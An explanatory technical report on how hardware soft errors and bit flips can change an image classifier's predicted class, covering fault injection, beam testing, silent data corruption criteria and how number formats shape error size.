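# Which hardware errors change a neural network's predicted class, and whether the rest can be ignored

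## How a classifier computes a class, and how hardware errors get in

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as truck, pedestrian or bird. The chip that runs it carries out millions or billions of arithmetic operations for each picture, and occasionally a bit comes out wrong. Most of these errors don't change the predicted class, but a few do, and a car that should have braked for a truck may then drive on. The traditional protection is to do the whole computation two or three times and compare the results, which takes too much energy and time for many uses. Engineers have therefore looked for less demanding methods that catch only the errors that change the result. How safe these methods are depends partly on what disturbs the hardware, which values the disturbance reaches, and how long a wrong value stays in use.

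### From pixels to a class

A very small classifier already contains the essentials. The example in Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, takes a picture of four grey pixels and three classes: cat, chicken and dog. Each class has four weights, one per pixel, and a constant called a bias. Training fixes these numbers beforehand. Using the trained network on new pictures, with the weights no longer changing, is inference. The score for chicken, with x₁ to x₄ standing for the brightness of the pixels, is

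o₂ = x₁w₁₂ + x₂w₂₂ + x₃w₃₂ + x₄w₄₂ + b₂

The hardware computes this sum with a chain of multiply-and-accumulate operations. Each operation multiplies a pixel by its weight and adds the product to a running total. The final total is the class's raw score, called its logit.

Suppose the logits for cat, chicken and dog are 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all three. The powers are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, and the probabilities are 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10, so the classifier predicts "chicken". Softmax preserves the order of the logits because a larger logit gives a larger power of e, so a program that needs only the predicted class can skip softmax and pick the largest logit.

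A hardware error can change the logits without changing the predicted class. If an error raised all three logits by the same amount, the probabilities would stay the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If an error raised the cat's logit from 1.0 to 2.0, the probability of chicken would fall from 69% to about 51%, but the classifier would still predict "chicken".

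Practical classifiers put many layers of such arithmetic between the pixels and the logits. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2017) examines four convolutional networks. Most layers in these networks slide a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the picture and compute one weighted sum at each position. Each sum then passes through an activation function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is called an activation, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. These layers may be separated by pooling layers, which keep only the largest activation in each small area, and normalisation layers, which adjust each activation according to its neighbours. AlexNet, one of the four networks, has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected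 ones, in which every input feeds every output. It ends in 1,000 logits, and the largest determines the predicted class, as in the four-pixel example.

### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives refined definitions of the usual terms for what can go wrong in any computing system. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. In a classifier, for example, a particle might strike a memory cell (the fault) and flip a bit in a stored weight (the error), causing the program to report a truck as a bird (the failure).

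The chain from fault to error to failure can stop at either link. A fault can lie dormant, as when a defective multiplier gives wrong results only for certain pairs of numbers and has not yet been given any of them. Avižienis and colleagues also stress that many errors never reach the part of the system that its users can observe. Under their definition, what counts as a failure depends on what the system is for. A drop in probability from 69% to 51% is harmless if the car's software reads only the label, but it may not be if another program reads the probability and brakes only above 60%.

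### What disturbs the hardware

The best-studied cause is radiation. Cosmic rays hitting the upper atmosphere produce showers of neutrons, and about 13 neutrons pass through each square centimetre per hour at sea level. A neutron has no charge, but it can release charged fragments when it hits an atomic nucleus in a chip. If enough charge gathers in a memory cell, the cell flips from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. In a logic circuit, the charge produces a brief pulse of current, which causes an error only if a storage element captures it. The chip is usually undamaged, so engineers call this a soft error, and writing the correct value again removes it. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022) states that radiation-induced soft errors dominate the error rates of commercial devices.

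Fluctuations in temperature and supply voltage can have similar effects. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) list them alongside particle strikes in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*. They say that smaller transistors and lower voltages have made graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large networks, more susceptible. The trend is less clear for a single memory cell, because a smaller cell needs less charge to flip but is also less likely to be hit by a particle.

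Lower voltage can also cause errors unrelated to radiation, because it makes signals travel more slowly through a circuit. If a signal arrives after the clock tick when the next circuit reads it, that circuit reads a wrong value. This is called a timing error. Some designers accept this risk because lower voltage saves energy. *ThUnderVolt* (Zhang, Rangineni and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way to run a neural-network accelerator (a chip built for this arithmetic) at reduced voltage and keep its accuracy even at high rates of timing errors.

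Other faults come from the silicon itself. Manufacturing leaves some circuits slower or weaker than others, and ageing slows them further. A circuit that barely finished within each clock cycle when new may later finish too late, perhaps only when the chip is hot. *ISimDL* (Colucci, Steininger and Shafique, 2023) makes the usual distinction between transient faults, which come from passing disturbances, and permanent faults, which are defects of the system. Marginal circuits don't fit neatly into either category, because their permanent defects cause errors only some of the time.

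If a passing disturbance spoiled one multiplication, running the same picture again will almost certainly give the right answer, and the difference between the two results will reveal the error. A defective multiplier may make the same mistake both times, so comparing the results may not reveal it. Operators of large data centres have found processors with such defects, and the machines' own error reporting had missed the errors.

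### Where an error sits and how long it lasts

In the general accelerator design that Li and colleagues describe, a weight moves from main memory to a large buffer on the chip, and then to one of many processing engines, each with its own multiplier, adder and small local buffers. Latches inside the arithmetic unit hold numbers briefly between steps. An error can enter at any of these places, and where it enters largely determines how many later calculations it corrupts.

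An error in a latch of the arithmetic unit lasts the shortest time. The hardware reads the wrong value once, so the error corrupts only one running total. It can still affect many later values, because that total becomes an activation that the next layer may use many times.

Buffers let the chip use the same number repeatedly without fetching it again, so any error in that number is reused too. A kernel applied at every position of a 28-by-28 grid uses each of its weights up to 784 times, so one flipped bit in a buffered weight can disturb up to 784 sums. A wrong activation in a buffer reaches every kernel that reads that part of the picture. Li and colleagues compared nine accelerators and found that some reuse weights and others partial sums, while Eyeriss, a research chip, reuses weights, image data and partial sums. The same flipped bit can therefore do more harm on one chip than on another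 running the same network. An error in a buffered activation lasts only until data from the next layer or the next picture overwrite it.

When a bit flips in a weight stored in main memory, every later inference uses the wrong value until someone reloads the model, which on a server may be weeks later. This error is persistent, even though a temporary disturbance caused it and the chip is undamaged. Classifying the same picture a second time does not expose the error, because both runs use the same wrong weight.

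Control logic, the circuitry that steers the computation, is harder to fit into this scheme. An Nvidia GPU runs threads in parallel in groups of 32, called warps, and a shared scheduler manages each warp. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues note from earlier work that one upset in the scheduler can corrupt the results of all 32 threads. An upset can also send the program to the wrong instruction or make it hang.

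### What error-correcting memory covers

Servers have long used error-correcting code (ECC) memory to protect against flipped bits. It stores extra check bits with the data, typically 8 for every 64. When the processor reads a word back, the memory controller recomputes the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. If a single bit has flipped, the pattern of mismatches shows which one, and the controller corrects it. The controller can detect two flipped bits in the same word but not repair them, and it may miss three or more. Many systems also read through their memory at intervals and write back corrected words, so that single flips are repaired before a second occurs in the same word. This is useful for weights, which may sit untouched in memory for a long time.

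ECC protects stored values. It cannot catch a wrong product from a multiplier, because the chip computes the check bits from that wrong product, and the two still agree when they are read back. On the two GPUs that Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested, a Tesla K40 and a Tesla V100, ECC covers the registers, shared memory and caches, but not the schedulers or arithmetic units. They report that ECC can cut the overall error rate by a factor of ten but has no effect on errors that start in the unprotected parts. Custom accelerators have the same gap. Li, Hari and colleagues observe in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, a 2025 update of the earlier accelerator study, that once ECC protects all the buffers, the latches in the arithmetic path become the weak point.

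ECC makes flipped bits in stored weights, the longest-lived soft errors, much rarer, but hardware with ECC still has short-lived errors in arithmetic and control, which no memory code can catch.

### What can come of a fault, and how to count it

Very often, a hardware error leaves the output identical to that of an error-free run, because the program overwrites the wrong value before reading it or a later step erases the difference. Other errors make the program crash or hang. A check such as ECC may also detect an error that it cannot correct and stop the program on purpose. Researchers usually classify crashes and these stops as detected unrecoverable errors, because in both cases someone can tell that something went wrong and restart the program.

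The remaining outcome is silent data corruption, in which the program finishes normally but gives a wrong result without warning. Li and colleagues found many cases in their injection experiments where a single soft error made a network misclassify a truck. In one illustration, the network classified it as a bird. For classifiers, researchers commonly divide silent corruptions into critical ones, which change the class, and tolerable ones, which change the scores but not the class.

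Engineers measure failure rates in FIT (failures in time), where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. Li and colleagues use the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 to derive a limit of 10 FIT for soft errors in the chip that runs a self-driving car's neural network. The network accelerator is only part of that chip, so its rate must be well below 10 FIT. Ten FIT is one failure per 100 million hours, or roughly 11,400 years of continuous driving for one car. A fleet of a million cars, each driving an hour a day, would reach 100 million hours in 100 days.

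A FIT figure means little unless we know what counts as a failure. The same chip running the same network has a lower rate if only a change of class counts than if any change in the output does.

### Provoking faults on purpose

Natural faults are too rare to study by waiting for them, so researchers use fault injection. They run a model once without errors to get a reference result, then run it again with a deliberately corrupted value and compare the two results. The update by Li and colleagues describes 3,000 random injections into each hardware component, with one bit flipped per run.

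Researchers can flip bits at several levels, and Chai and colleagues describe the trade-offs of each. Changing weights or activations in software is fast but ignores much of what a real GPU does, and Colucci and colleagues acknowledge that their own method of this kind leaves out faults in control logic. Simulating the chip's internal circuits is the most faithful approach, but it is orders of magnitude slower than running the real hardware, and manufacturers do not publish the internals of their newest GPUs. Chai and colleagues worked between these two levels, flipping bits in the registers that individual instructions use on a real GPU.

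In a beam test, researchers place a running chip in a beam of neutrons, so they don't have to choose where to put the fault. The neutrons have energies similar to those in the atmosphere but arrive hundreds of millions of times faster. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues used beams of about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second at the ChipIR facility in Britain and at Los Alamos in the United States. They kept errors below one per thousand runs so that two would rarely occur in the same run and the counts could be scaled down to natural conditions. For example, if a chip showed 100 errors after 100 billion neutrons per square centimetre, about eight hours in such a beam, its error rate at 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour would be 13 FIT, or 13 errors per billion hours.

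The beam reaches every circuit in its path, including those that injection tools cannot reach, but the researchers see only the final output and cannot tell which circuit failed. Injection results are only as realistic as the faults its users think to inject. For YOLOv3, a network that finds objects in pictures, the rate of missed or wrong detections measured with the beam was 8.66 times the rate from injecting single flipped bits. The gap nearly closed when Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues injected faults that corrupted whole groups of threads.

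## What counts as a class-changing error

An error is class-changing if it makes the classifier give a different answer from the one it would otherwise have given. More exactly, let c(x) be the class with the largest logit in the fault-free run on input x. Let c(x, e) be the class with the largest logit when the same network processes the same input and error e occurs. The error is class-changing for x if

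c(x, e) ≠ c(x)

Whether an error is class-changing depends on the input as well as the error, because the same flipped weight can change the prediction for one picture from truck to bird and leave the predictions for the next thousand pictures unchanged. It doesn't matter whether c(x) was correct.

Errors that do not change the predicted class are either masked, meaning they leave every logit the same, or tolerated, meaning they change the logits but not which one is largest. Suppose the logits are 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. If an error alters a negative sum early in the network and the sum stays negative, ReLU still turns it into zero, so the error is masked. An error that raises the cat logit to 2.0 is tolerated because the chicken logit is still the largest, but one that raises it to 2.5 changes the class to cat. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep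 Neural Network Accelerator Pipeline* (2025) sorts bit flips in an accelerator's registers into the same three groups by comparing each run with a fault-free run on the same picture. Crashes and hangs fall outside these groups because they produce no class to compare.

### Older ideas of a harmless error

Processor designers had to decide which errors matter long before neural-network chips existed. Counting every flipped bit as a failure made chips look less reliable than they were and led to needless protection. In the early 2000s designers began to estimate an architectural vulnerability factor (AVF) for each part of a chip, which is the probability that a flipped bit there causes an error in the program's final output. The branch predictor, a circuit that guesses which instructions will come next, has an AVF of zero because a wrong guess slows the program but never changes its output.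 The program counter, which holds the address of the current instruction, has an AVF close to 100%. A part's error rate is its raw fault rate multiplied by its AVF.

Li and colleagues calculate failure rates for neural-network accelerators in the same way:

FIT = sum over all components of (raw FIT per bit × number of bits × SDC probability)

The raw error rate for chips with 16-nanometre features is estimated at 20.49 FIT per megabit. If one flip in a hundred causes silent data corruption (SDC), a one-megabit buffer adds about 0.2 FIT. The definition of failure affects this result by changing the fraction of flips that count as corruptions.

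AVF normally treats a program's output as either right or wrong. Li and Yeung (2007), in *Application-Level Correctness and its Impact on Fault Tolerance*, proposed a looser test, which accepts a run if its result is good enough for the user. An extended version, *Exploiting Application-Level Correctness for Low-Cost Fault Tolerance* (2008), reports fault injections into nine programs. Two of them deal with classification. One sorts web pages into types, and the other trains a support vector machine classifier. For these two, Li and Yeung accepted a run if no more than 5% of its answers differed from the fault-free run. Among faults that made the output numerically wrong or crashed the program, 45.8% still gave an acceptable result in the six multimedia and AI programs, compared with 17.6% in the other three programs, two of which compress files without loss.

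The 5% limit is a judgement, as Li and Yeung found no standard for it in the literature. They argued that it was small because the AI programs' fault-free results were at least 15% away from perfect ones. They also say that no single limit suits every user, and that their test does not count late but correct results as failures, though real-time systems cannot accept them. A limit on the average is of little use for a car's classifier, which needs a test of single predictions because the car acts on each picture as it arrives.

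### The four criteria of Li and colleagues

The 2017 accelerator study supplied such a test, and much later work has adopted its terms. The paper had more than 599 citations by October 2024. Li and colleagues used four image classifiers. AlexNet, CaffeNet and NiN sort images into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and ConvNet sorts very small pictures into the ten classes of CIFAR-10. AlexNet and CaffeNet have almost the same design. NiN has twelve convolutional layers and no fully connected ones, and ConvNet has three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones.

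Li and colleagues had no access to the accelerators' circuit designs, so they adapted an open-source simulator and matched each line of its code to the hardware component that would execute it. They injected 3,000 single-bit faults per latch. Their SDC probability excludes faults that never reach a value visible to the program. They also injected no faults into control logic, main memory or the host processor, so their results cover errors in data but not in control flow.

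The usual test for silent data corruption compares outputs bit by bit. Li and colleagues considered this misleading for a classifier, which returns a ranked list of classes, usually with a confidence score for each (the softmax probability). They defined four kinds of corruption instead:

- SDC-1: the top-ranked class differs from that of the fault-free run.
- SDC-5: the top-ranked class is not among the top five of the fault-free run.
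- SDC-10%: the confidence score of the top-ranked class differs by more than 10% from its fault-free value.
- SDC-20%: the same, with a limit of 20%.

SDC-1 is the class-changing error defined above. Li and colleagues consider it the most critical of the four because later software typically uses the top-ranked class. Every SDC-5 is also an SDC-1, since the fault-free top class is one of the fault-free top five. An error can meet the two confidence criteria without changing the class. The tolerated error that lowered the probability of chicken from 69% to 51% reduced it by about a quarter, so it counts as both SDC-10% and SDC-20% even though the class stayed the same. The definition is less clear when the class changes. If the top result goes from truck at 69% to bird at 69%, the top score is unchanged, but truck's score has fallen sharply.

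On the three ImageNet networks, the criteria gave nearly the same probabilities. Only SDC-1 and SDC-5 apply to NiN, which has no softmax layer and so no confidence scores. Li and colleagues explain that when an error changes the top class among 1,000, the new top class probably comes from outside the original top five, and the confidence score probably changes by more than 20%. A rough calculation supports them. If the new top class were random, it would come from second to fifth place 4 times out of 999, or 0.4% of the time. With ten classes, it would do so 4 times out of 9, or 44% of the time.

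The criteria diverged in ConvNet. SDC-5 was rare because the new top-ranked class was usually among the original top five, while SDC-10% and SDC-20% were much more common than in the other networks. Li and colleagues attribute both results to the small number of classes. But ConvNet is also shallower than the other networks and lacks the normalisation layers of AlexNet and CaffeNet, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of classes.

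Because SDC-1 and SDC-5 agree on ImageNet, most of the errors that changed the class there must have greatly disrupted the ranking. If slight disturbances had caused most of the class changes, the runner-up would often have become the top class, and SDC-5 would have been well below SDC-1.

Li and colleagues used SDC-1 for the rest of the paper, calling it simply "SDC", because the choice of criterion made little difference on three of the four networks. The term now has two meanings in the literature. The older meaning of silent data corruption (SDC) also includes errors that alter the network's output without changing the predicted class. Two papers can therefore report very different SDC rates for similar hardware even when their findings are consistent.

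### Tolerable and critical errors in beam tests

Researchers who test chips in particle beams usually speak of critical and tolerable errors instead. In *Selective Hardening for Neural Networks in FPGAs*, Libano, Wilson and colleagues (2019) tested two networks on FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user lays out by loading a configuration memory. One network sorts irises into three species, and the other reads handwritten digits. They called a corrupted output critical if its class differed from the expected one, and tolerable otherwise. This count excludes masked errors, which leave the output unchanged. Most corrupted outputs were tolerable in both networks, so Libano and colleagues proposed triplicating only the most vulnerable layers.

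Counting only critical errors instead of all corrupted outputs can change how two designs compare. Libano, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Impact of Quantization, Accuracy, and Radiation on the Reliability*, compared a digit-reading network with a version whose convolutional weights can only be −1 or +1. The simplified version needs fewer circuits, so neutrons have less to hit. They estimated that it would produce 39% fewer corrupted outputs, but 38% of its corrupted outputs were critical, compared with 26% for the original. For every 100 corrupted outputs from the original, 26 of them critical, the simplified network would produce 61, about 23 of them critical. It would therefore produce only about 11% fewer critical errors.

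### The fault-free run, the true label and accuracy

The "expected" class in a beam test could mean the class that the fault-free network gives or the class that the picture shows. These differ whenever the fault-free network is wrong, which happens about 7% of the time for the digit reader in the 2020 study. Libano and colleagues noticed that a hardware error sometimes corrects one of these wrong answers, and they called this a "benign error". Li and colleagues use "benign" in nearly the opposite sense, for an error that leaves the outcome unchanged.

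In this report, a hardware error is class-changing if it changes the class the network predicts in a fault-free run, even if the new class is correct. A detector that catches such an accidental correction and repeats the computation will restore the wrong answer. The correction still counts as an error because the same fault may make a right answer wrong on the next picture, and the outputs alone don't show which has happened. The fault-free run is also the only reference that separates errors caused by the hardware from the network's own.

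For estimating how often classes change, it seems to matter little whether the network was right to begin with. Laskar, Rahman and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures between Algorithmic Inaccuracy and Transient Hardware Faults*, injected faults into 30 models and reported results separately for pictures that the model had classified correctly and incorrectly. VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, kept its prediction in 96.57% of the runs on the first group and 96.13% on the second. For ResNet50, another ImageNet classifier, both figures were 98.33%. (Laskar and colleagues call this the masking probability, but it includes tolerated errors.)

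A third yardstick is accuracy, the share of a test set that the network classifies correctly. It can hide changed classes completely. Suppose a network gets 800 of 1,000 pictures right in fault-free runs, and that one error then occurs during each inference:

| Fault-free answer | Answer with the error | Inferences | Class changed? | Change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 790 | No | 0 |
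| Right | Wrong | 10 | Yes | −10 |
| Wrong | Right | 10 | Yes | +10 |
| Wrong | The same wrong class | 185 | No | 0 |
| Wrong | A different wrong class | 5 | Yes | 0 |

Accuracy is 80% with and without the hardware errors, even though they changed 25 predictions. Checking the faulty runs against the labels would not identify these changes either, because it would find 200 wrong answers, 185 of which are unrelated to the hardware errors.

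Let h be the number of harmful changes, l the number of lucky corrections, w the number of changes from one wrong class to another, and N the number of inferences. Then

share of changed classes = (h + l + w) / N

fall in accuracy = (h − l) / N

The fall in accuracy cannot exceed the share of changed classes, and it equals that share only if both l and w are zero. Exact cancellation, as in the table, is improbable. Libano and colleagues found lucky corrections almost negligible compared with the other kinds of error, which makes sense when only one class is right. Accuracy usually falls when errors occur, but by less than the share of predictions that changed.

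Many studies nevertheless report accuracy. *RAPID-DNN* (2026), a method for partitioning a network across small devices, corrupts each weight or activation with a fixed probability and measures reliability by the average loss of accuracy. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) plots accuracy against the number of faults for two networks with ten classes. Accuracy drops as faults accumulate and levels off at 10%, the accuracy of random guessing. A network that started at 90% accuracy would lose 80 percentage points, but about 90% of its predictions would change, because a random guess matches the fault-free prediction only one time in ten. Averages like these are reasonable for comparing two designs under many faults, but they cannot show which individual errors a detector needs to catch.

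Judged against true labels, hardware errors nearly disappear behind the network's ordinary mistakes. A network with accuracy a gives on average a/(1 − a) right answers for each wrong one. Libano and colleagues extend this to include radiation:

mean executions between failures = a / (1 + cft − a)

Here c is the chip's sensitive area, f the number of neutrons per unit of area and time, and t the duration of one inference. Their digit reader is about 93% accurate, so it fails after 13 or 14 executions on average. At sea level cft is around 10⁻²⁰, so radiation has no visible effect on that figure. They calculate that even for a network with 99.99% accuracy, radiation would begin to matter only when cft reached about 10⁻⁵.

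### Changes that matter to a driver

Laskar and colleagues set out to test whether it is worth protecting a network from hardware errors if it already misclassifies one picture in fourteen and hardware errors are much rarer. They suspected that a network's own mistakes tend to be between similar classes, such as a cat taken for a dog, while a flipped bit can change the answer to any class. A self-driving car that mistakes a bus for a cab will still brake, but it may not if it mistakes the bus for an albatross.

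They sorted the classes of ImageNet and CIFAR-100 by how a car should react to them. Supergroup A holds things a car must respond to in specific ways. For CIFAR-100, it has five groups: people, large animals, two-wheelers, four-wheelers and large outdoor objects. Supergroup B holds household objects, small animals and other things that matter less. An error is a safety-critical misclassification if it changes the prediction from A to B, or from one group within A to another. Changes within a group, within B or from B to A do not count.

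Misclassifying a truck as a bird is safety-critical, while misclassifying a dog as another breed is not, although both are class-changing errors. Injected faults made models classify a man as a mushroom and a baby as a snail. On CIFAR-100, an average of 37% of the class changes caused by injected faults were safety-critical, about 2.3 times the share among mistakes the models made without faults. On ImageNet, the figure was 26%, about 4.1 times the share without faults.

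These figures show that a class change from a hardware fault is more dangerous on average than an ordinary mistake, but not that hardware faults cause more danger in total. The ImageNet models misclassify 20% to 30% of pictures without any fault. If about 6% of those mistakes are safety-critical, they make up 1% to 2% of all pictures. Injected faults changed the class in 1% to 4% of runs, so at most about 1% of the runs with a fault had a safety-critical change, and hardly any run has a fault in normal operation. Protection therefore has to be justified by the severity of the errors that faults cause, or by the strict failure limits that apply to a car's hardware regardless of how accurate its network is.

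The grouping is debatable. Laskar and colleagues treat mistaking a flower for a boy as harmless because it only makes the car overcautious, but braking hard on a motorway for a boy who isn't there can also cause a crash. They also class rockets as four-wheelers. Rahman, Laskar and Li (2024), in *Investigating the impact of transient hardware faults on deep learning neural network inference*, repeated the comparison with several other groupings. Hardware faults still produced a larger share of safety-critical changes than the models' own mistakes did, so the main finding does not depend on one grouping.

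Any such weighting is specific to one application. A program that identifies dog breeds for a vet would need quite different groups. Testing only whether the class changed requires no such decisions, and an engineer who has recorded the changed classes can weight them afterwards for a car or a clinic. But this test does not measure confidence, so it counts an error as tolerated if the class stays the same, however far the score has fallen.

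### Ties and undefined scores

The definition assumes that every run has exactly one top class, but two classes can tie for the highest logit. Ties are rare with 32-bit floating-point numbers. They are more likely on a chip that stores logits as 8-bit integers, which allow only 256 different values for what may be 1,000 classes. Software commonly breaks a tie by choosing the class that comes first in its list. An error that raises the runner-up's logit to equal the winner's then changes the predicted class only if the runner-up comes before the winner in that list.

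When two classes have nearly equal scores, the fault-free prediction used as the reference can also be unreliable. Adding the same floating-point numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum, and some GPU programs do not fix the order. Two fault-free runs on the same picture may therefore give different classes, and a researcher who did not check for this would blame such a change on the injected fault.

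When a logit is undefined, whether the error is tolerated or class-changing can depend on the software. Floating-point hardware returns NaN ("not a number") when an operation has no meaningful result, such as infinity minus infinity. Any test of whether NaN is larger or smaller than another number is false, so a simple loop that keeps the largest logit so far will skip a NaN in the middle of the list and may still return the fault-free class. The NumPy and PyTorch libraries instead treat NaN as the largest value and return its position.

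If the program applies softmax before choosing a class, a single NaN makes every probability NaN, because softmax divides each one by a sum that includes it. The program will then typically return the first class in the list, which for ImageNet is the tench, a fish. If the fault-free run also predicted tench, the class will not have changed, even though every score is meaningless. Counting such outputs separately, as detected errors, is safer. A program can test for NaN with very little computation and respond as it would to a crash, by running the network on the picture again.

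## How far a single flipped bit moves a number

The harm a flipped bit can do depends first on how far it moves the number containing it. In the 16-bit floating-point format that many networks use, one flip can turn 0.75 into 0.7505 or 49,152, depending on which bit it hits.

### Sixteen ways to corrupt 0.75

Floating point works like scientific notation in base 2. The 16-bit version, float16, has one sign bit s, five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits. Read the exponent bits as a whole number e from 0 to 31, and the mantissa bits as a whole number m from 0 to 1,023. For e from 1 to 30,

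value = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

The exponent sets a power of two, and the mantissa sets where the number falls between that power and the next. The format reserves e = 0 for zero and very small numbers, and e = 31 for infinity and NaN.

Suppose a network holds an activation of 0.75, which is 1.5 × 2^(−1). Then s = 0, e = 14 and m = 512, and the stored bits are 0 01110 1000000000. Engineers number them from 15 on the left to 0 on the right.

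| Bit | Part | Flip | 0.75 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Sign | 0 → 1 | −0.75 |
| 14 | Exponent | 0 → 1 | 49,152 |
| 13 | Exponent | 1 → 0 | 0.0029 |
| 12 | Exponent | 1 → 0 | 0.0469 |
| 11 | Exponent | 1 → 0 | 0.1875 |
| 10 | Exponent | 0 → 1 | 1.5 |
| 9 | Mantissa | 1 → 0 | 0.5 |
| 8 | Mantissa | 0 → 1 | 0.875 |
| 7 | Mantissa | 0 → 1 | 0.8125 |
| 6 | Mantissa | 0 → 1 | 0.7813 |
| 5 | Mantissa | 0 → 1 | 0.7656 |
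| 4 | Mantissa | 0 → 1 | 0.7578 |
| 3 | Mantissa | 0 → 1 | 0.7539 |
| 2 | Mantissa | 0 → 1 | 0.7520 |
| 1 | Mantissa | 0 → 1 | 0.7510 |
| 0 | Mantissa | 0 → 1 | 0.7505 |

Only the flip of bit 14 more than doubles the number. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) derive the general rules in *RangeGuard*, a proposal for protecting memory. A mantissa flip moves a number by at most half its size, and a sign flip moves it by exactly twice its size. An exponent flip multiplies or divides the number by 2^(2^p), where p is 0 for the lowest exponent bit, 1 for the next, and so on. In float16 these factors are 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536.

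The rule for exponents doesn't hold when e is 0 or 31, either before or after the flip. The number 1.5 has e = 15, or 01111 in binary, so flipping bit 14 gives e = 31. Since its mantissa isn't zero, the result is NaN. The same flip turns exactly 1 into infinity. ReLU outputs many zeros, and this flip changes a zero to 2.

Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 can cause a much larger error than flipping it from 1 to 0. A flip from 1 to 0 moves the number towards zero, so the error cannot exceed the number's own size. For example, a float16 activation of 3 becomes about 0.00003 when bit 14 flips, and the next layer loses one term from a sum that may have hundreds. A flip from 0 to 1 can instead add a term far larger than all the others together. Bit 14 is 0 in every float16 number between −2 and 2, and activations tend to cluster around zero, so a flip in this bit usually goes from 0 to 1. Li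 and colleagues found in their injections that flips from 0 to 1 in the high exponent bits changed the class more often than flips from 1 to 0.

### Formats with more range than the network needs

Bfloat16 also has 16 bits, but eight are for the exponent and seven for the mantissa, so it covers the same range as 32-bit floating point (float32) with less precision. An activation of 0.75 has a stored exponent of 126 in bfloat16. Flipping the top exponent bit raises the stored exponent to 254 and the activation to 1.5 × 2^127, or about 2.6 × 10^38.

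An 8-bit integer format has no exponent. Suppose each step stands for 1/32, so the 256 values run from −4 to just under 4. Then 0.75 is 24 steps, or 00011000. Flipping the 64-step bit gives 2.75, and flipping the 32-step bit gives 1.75. In two's complement, the usual encoding, the sign bit is worth −128 steps, so flipping it gives −3.25. No single flip can move the number by more than 4. Flipping the lowest bit moves it by 0.03, about 64 times as much as in float16, but a network that works in 8 bits already tolerates rounding errors of about that size.

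According to *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026), the largest possible error grows as 2^B in an integer with B bits and as 2^(2^E) in a floating-point number with E exponent bits. Quantised networks store their values as small integers, but they also need a scale factor (1/32 in this example), and if it is a floating-point number, a flip in it can distort every value that uses it. These networks also add up their products in wider integers, typically of 32 bits, where a high bit is worth much more. They then convert the sums back to 8 bits, which caps any that are too large. *ReaLM* (2025), a study of language models, found that this conversion limits the effect of high-bit errors.

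Errors are more dangerous when the number format has a wider range than the network needs. In AlexNet's fault-free runs, activations lie between about −692 and 663 in the first layer and between −6 and 16 in the last. Float16 extends to 65,504 and bfloat16 to about 3.4 × 10^38, and only errors produce values near those limits in this network.

Li and colleagues separated the effect of range from that of word length by comparing two 32-bit fixed-point formats. In fixed point, each bit adds a fixed amount, as in an integer. The wide-range format has 21 bits before the binary point and 10 after it, and the narrow-range format has 5 before and 26 after. Bit 30, the highest below the sign, is worth 1,048,576 in the wide format and 16 in the narrow one. Flipping it changed CaffeNet's predicted class in 26.65% of cases in the wide format and 0.22% in the narrow one. In AlexNet, flips across all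 bit positions changed the class 7.19% of the time in the wide format, 240 times the rate in the narrow one. The rate in float32 was 0.38%.

The narrow format can represent only numbers between −32 and 32, while CaffeNet's first-layer activations run from about −870 to 609, so it clips some of them even when the hardware works perfectly. The reference run uses the same format, so these figures don't include any accuracy lost to clipping as class changes.

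The choice between the two formats mattered much less for ConvNet. Li and colleagues estimated that the arithmetic path had a failure rate of 2.45 FIT in the wide format and 1.73 in the narrow one, compared with 0.42 and 0.002 for AlexNet. Besides ConvNet's small number of layers and classes, surplus range may contribute to its sensitivity to errors. Its first-layer activations stay within about 1.5 of zero, so even the narrow format, which reaches 32, has about twenty times the range that this layer needs.

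### The evidence by bit position

Injection experiments largely match the arithmetic. In NiN, Li and colleagues found that only flips in the high exponent bits, not the sign or mantissa, were likely to change the class in float32 and float16. In the fixed-point formats, only flips in the bits before the binary point mattered. In AlexNet with float16, 80% of the corrupted activations that led to a changed class lay outside the layer's fault-free range, compared with 9.67% of the benign ones. Range checks rely on this difference, but a fifth of the harmful values were within the normal range.

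*From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a harsher test on newer networks by engineers at the chip maker AMD. They flipped the same bit in every value of a chosen intermediate result, one bit position at a time. For classifiers, they counted how many of the lowest bits they could leave unprotected before accuracy fell by more than one percentage point. ResNet-50 tolerated flips in the lowest 11 bits of float16, 8 of bfloat16 and 24 of float32. In each format, those bits are the whole mantissa plus the lowest exponent bit, and flipping that exponent bit doubles or halves a number. The most sensitive image generators tolerated only 6 bits in float16 and 4 in bfloat16. Flipping a bit that is harmless to a classifier can therefore spoil a generated image, because every small change may be visible.

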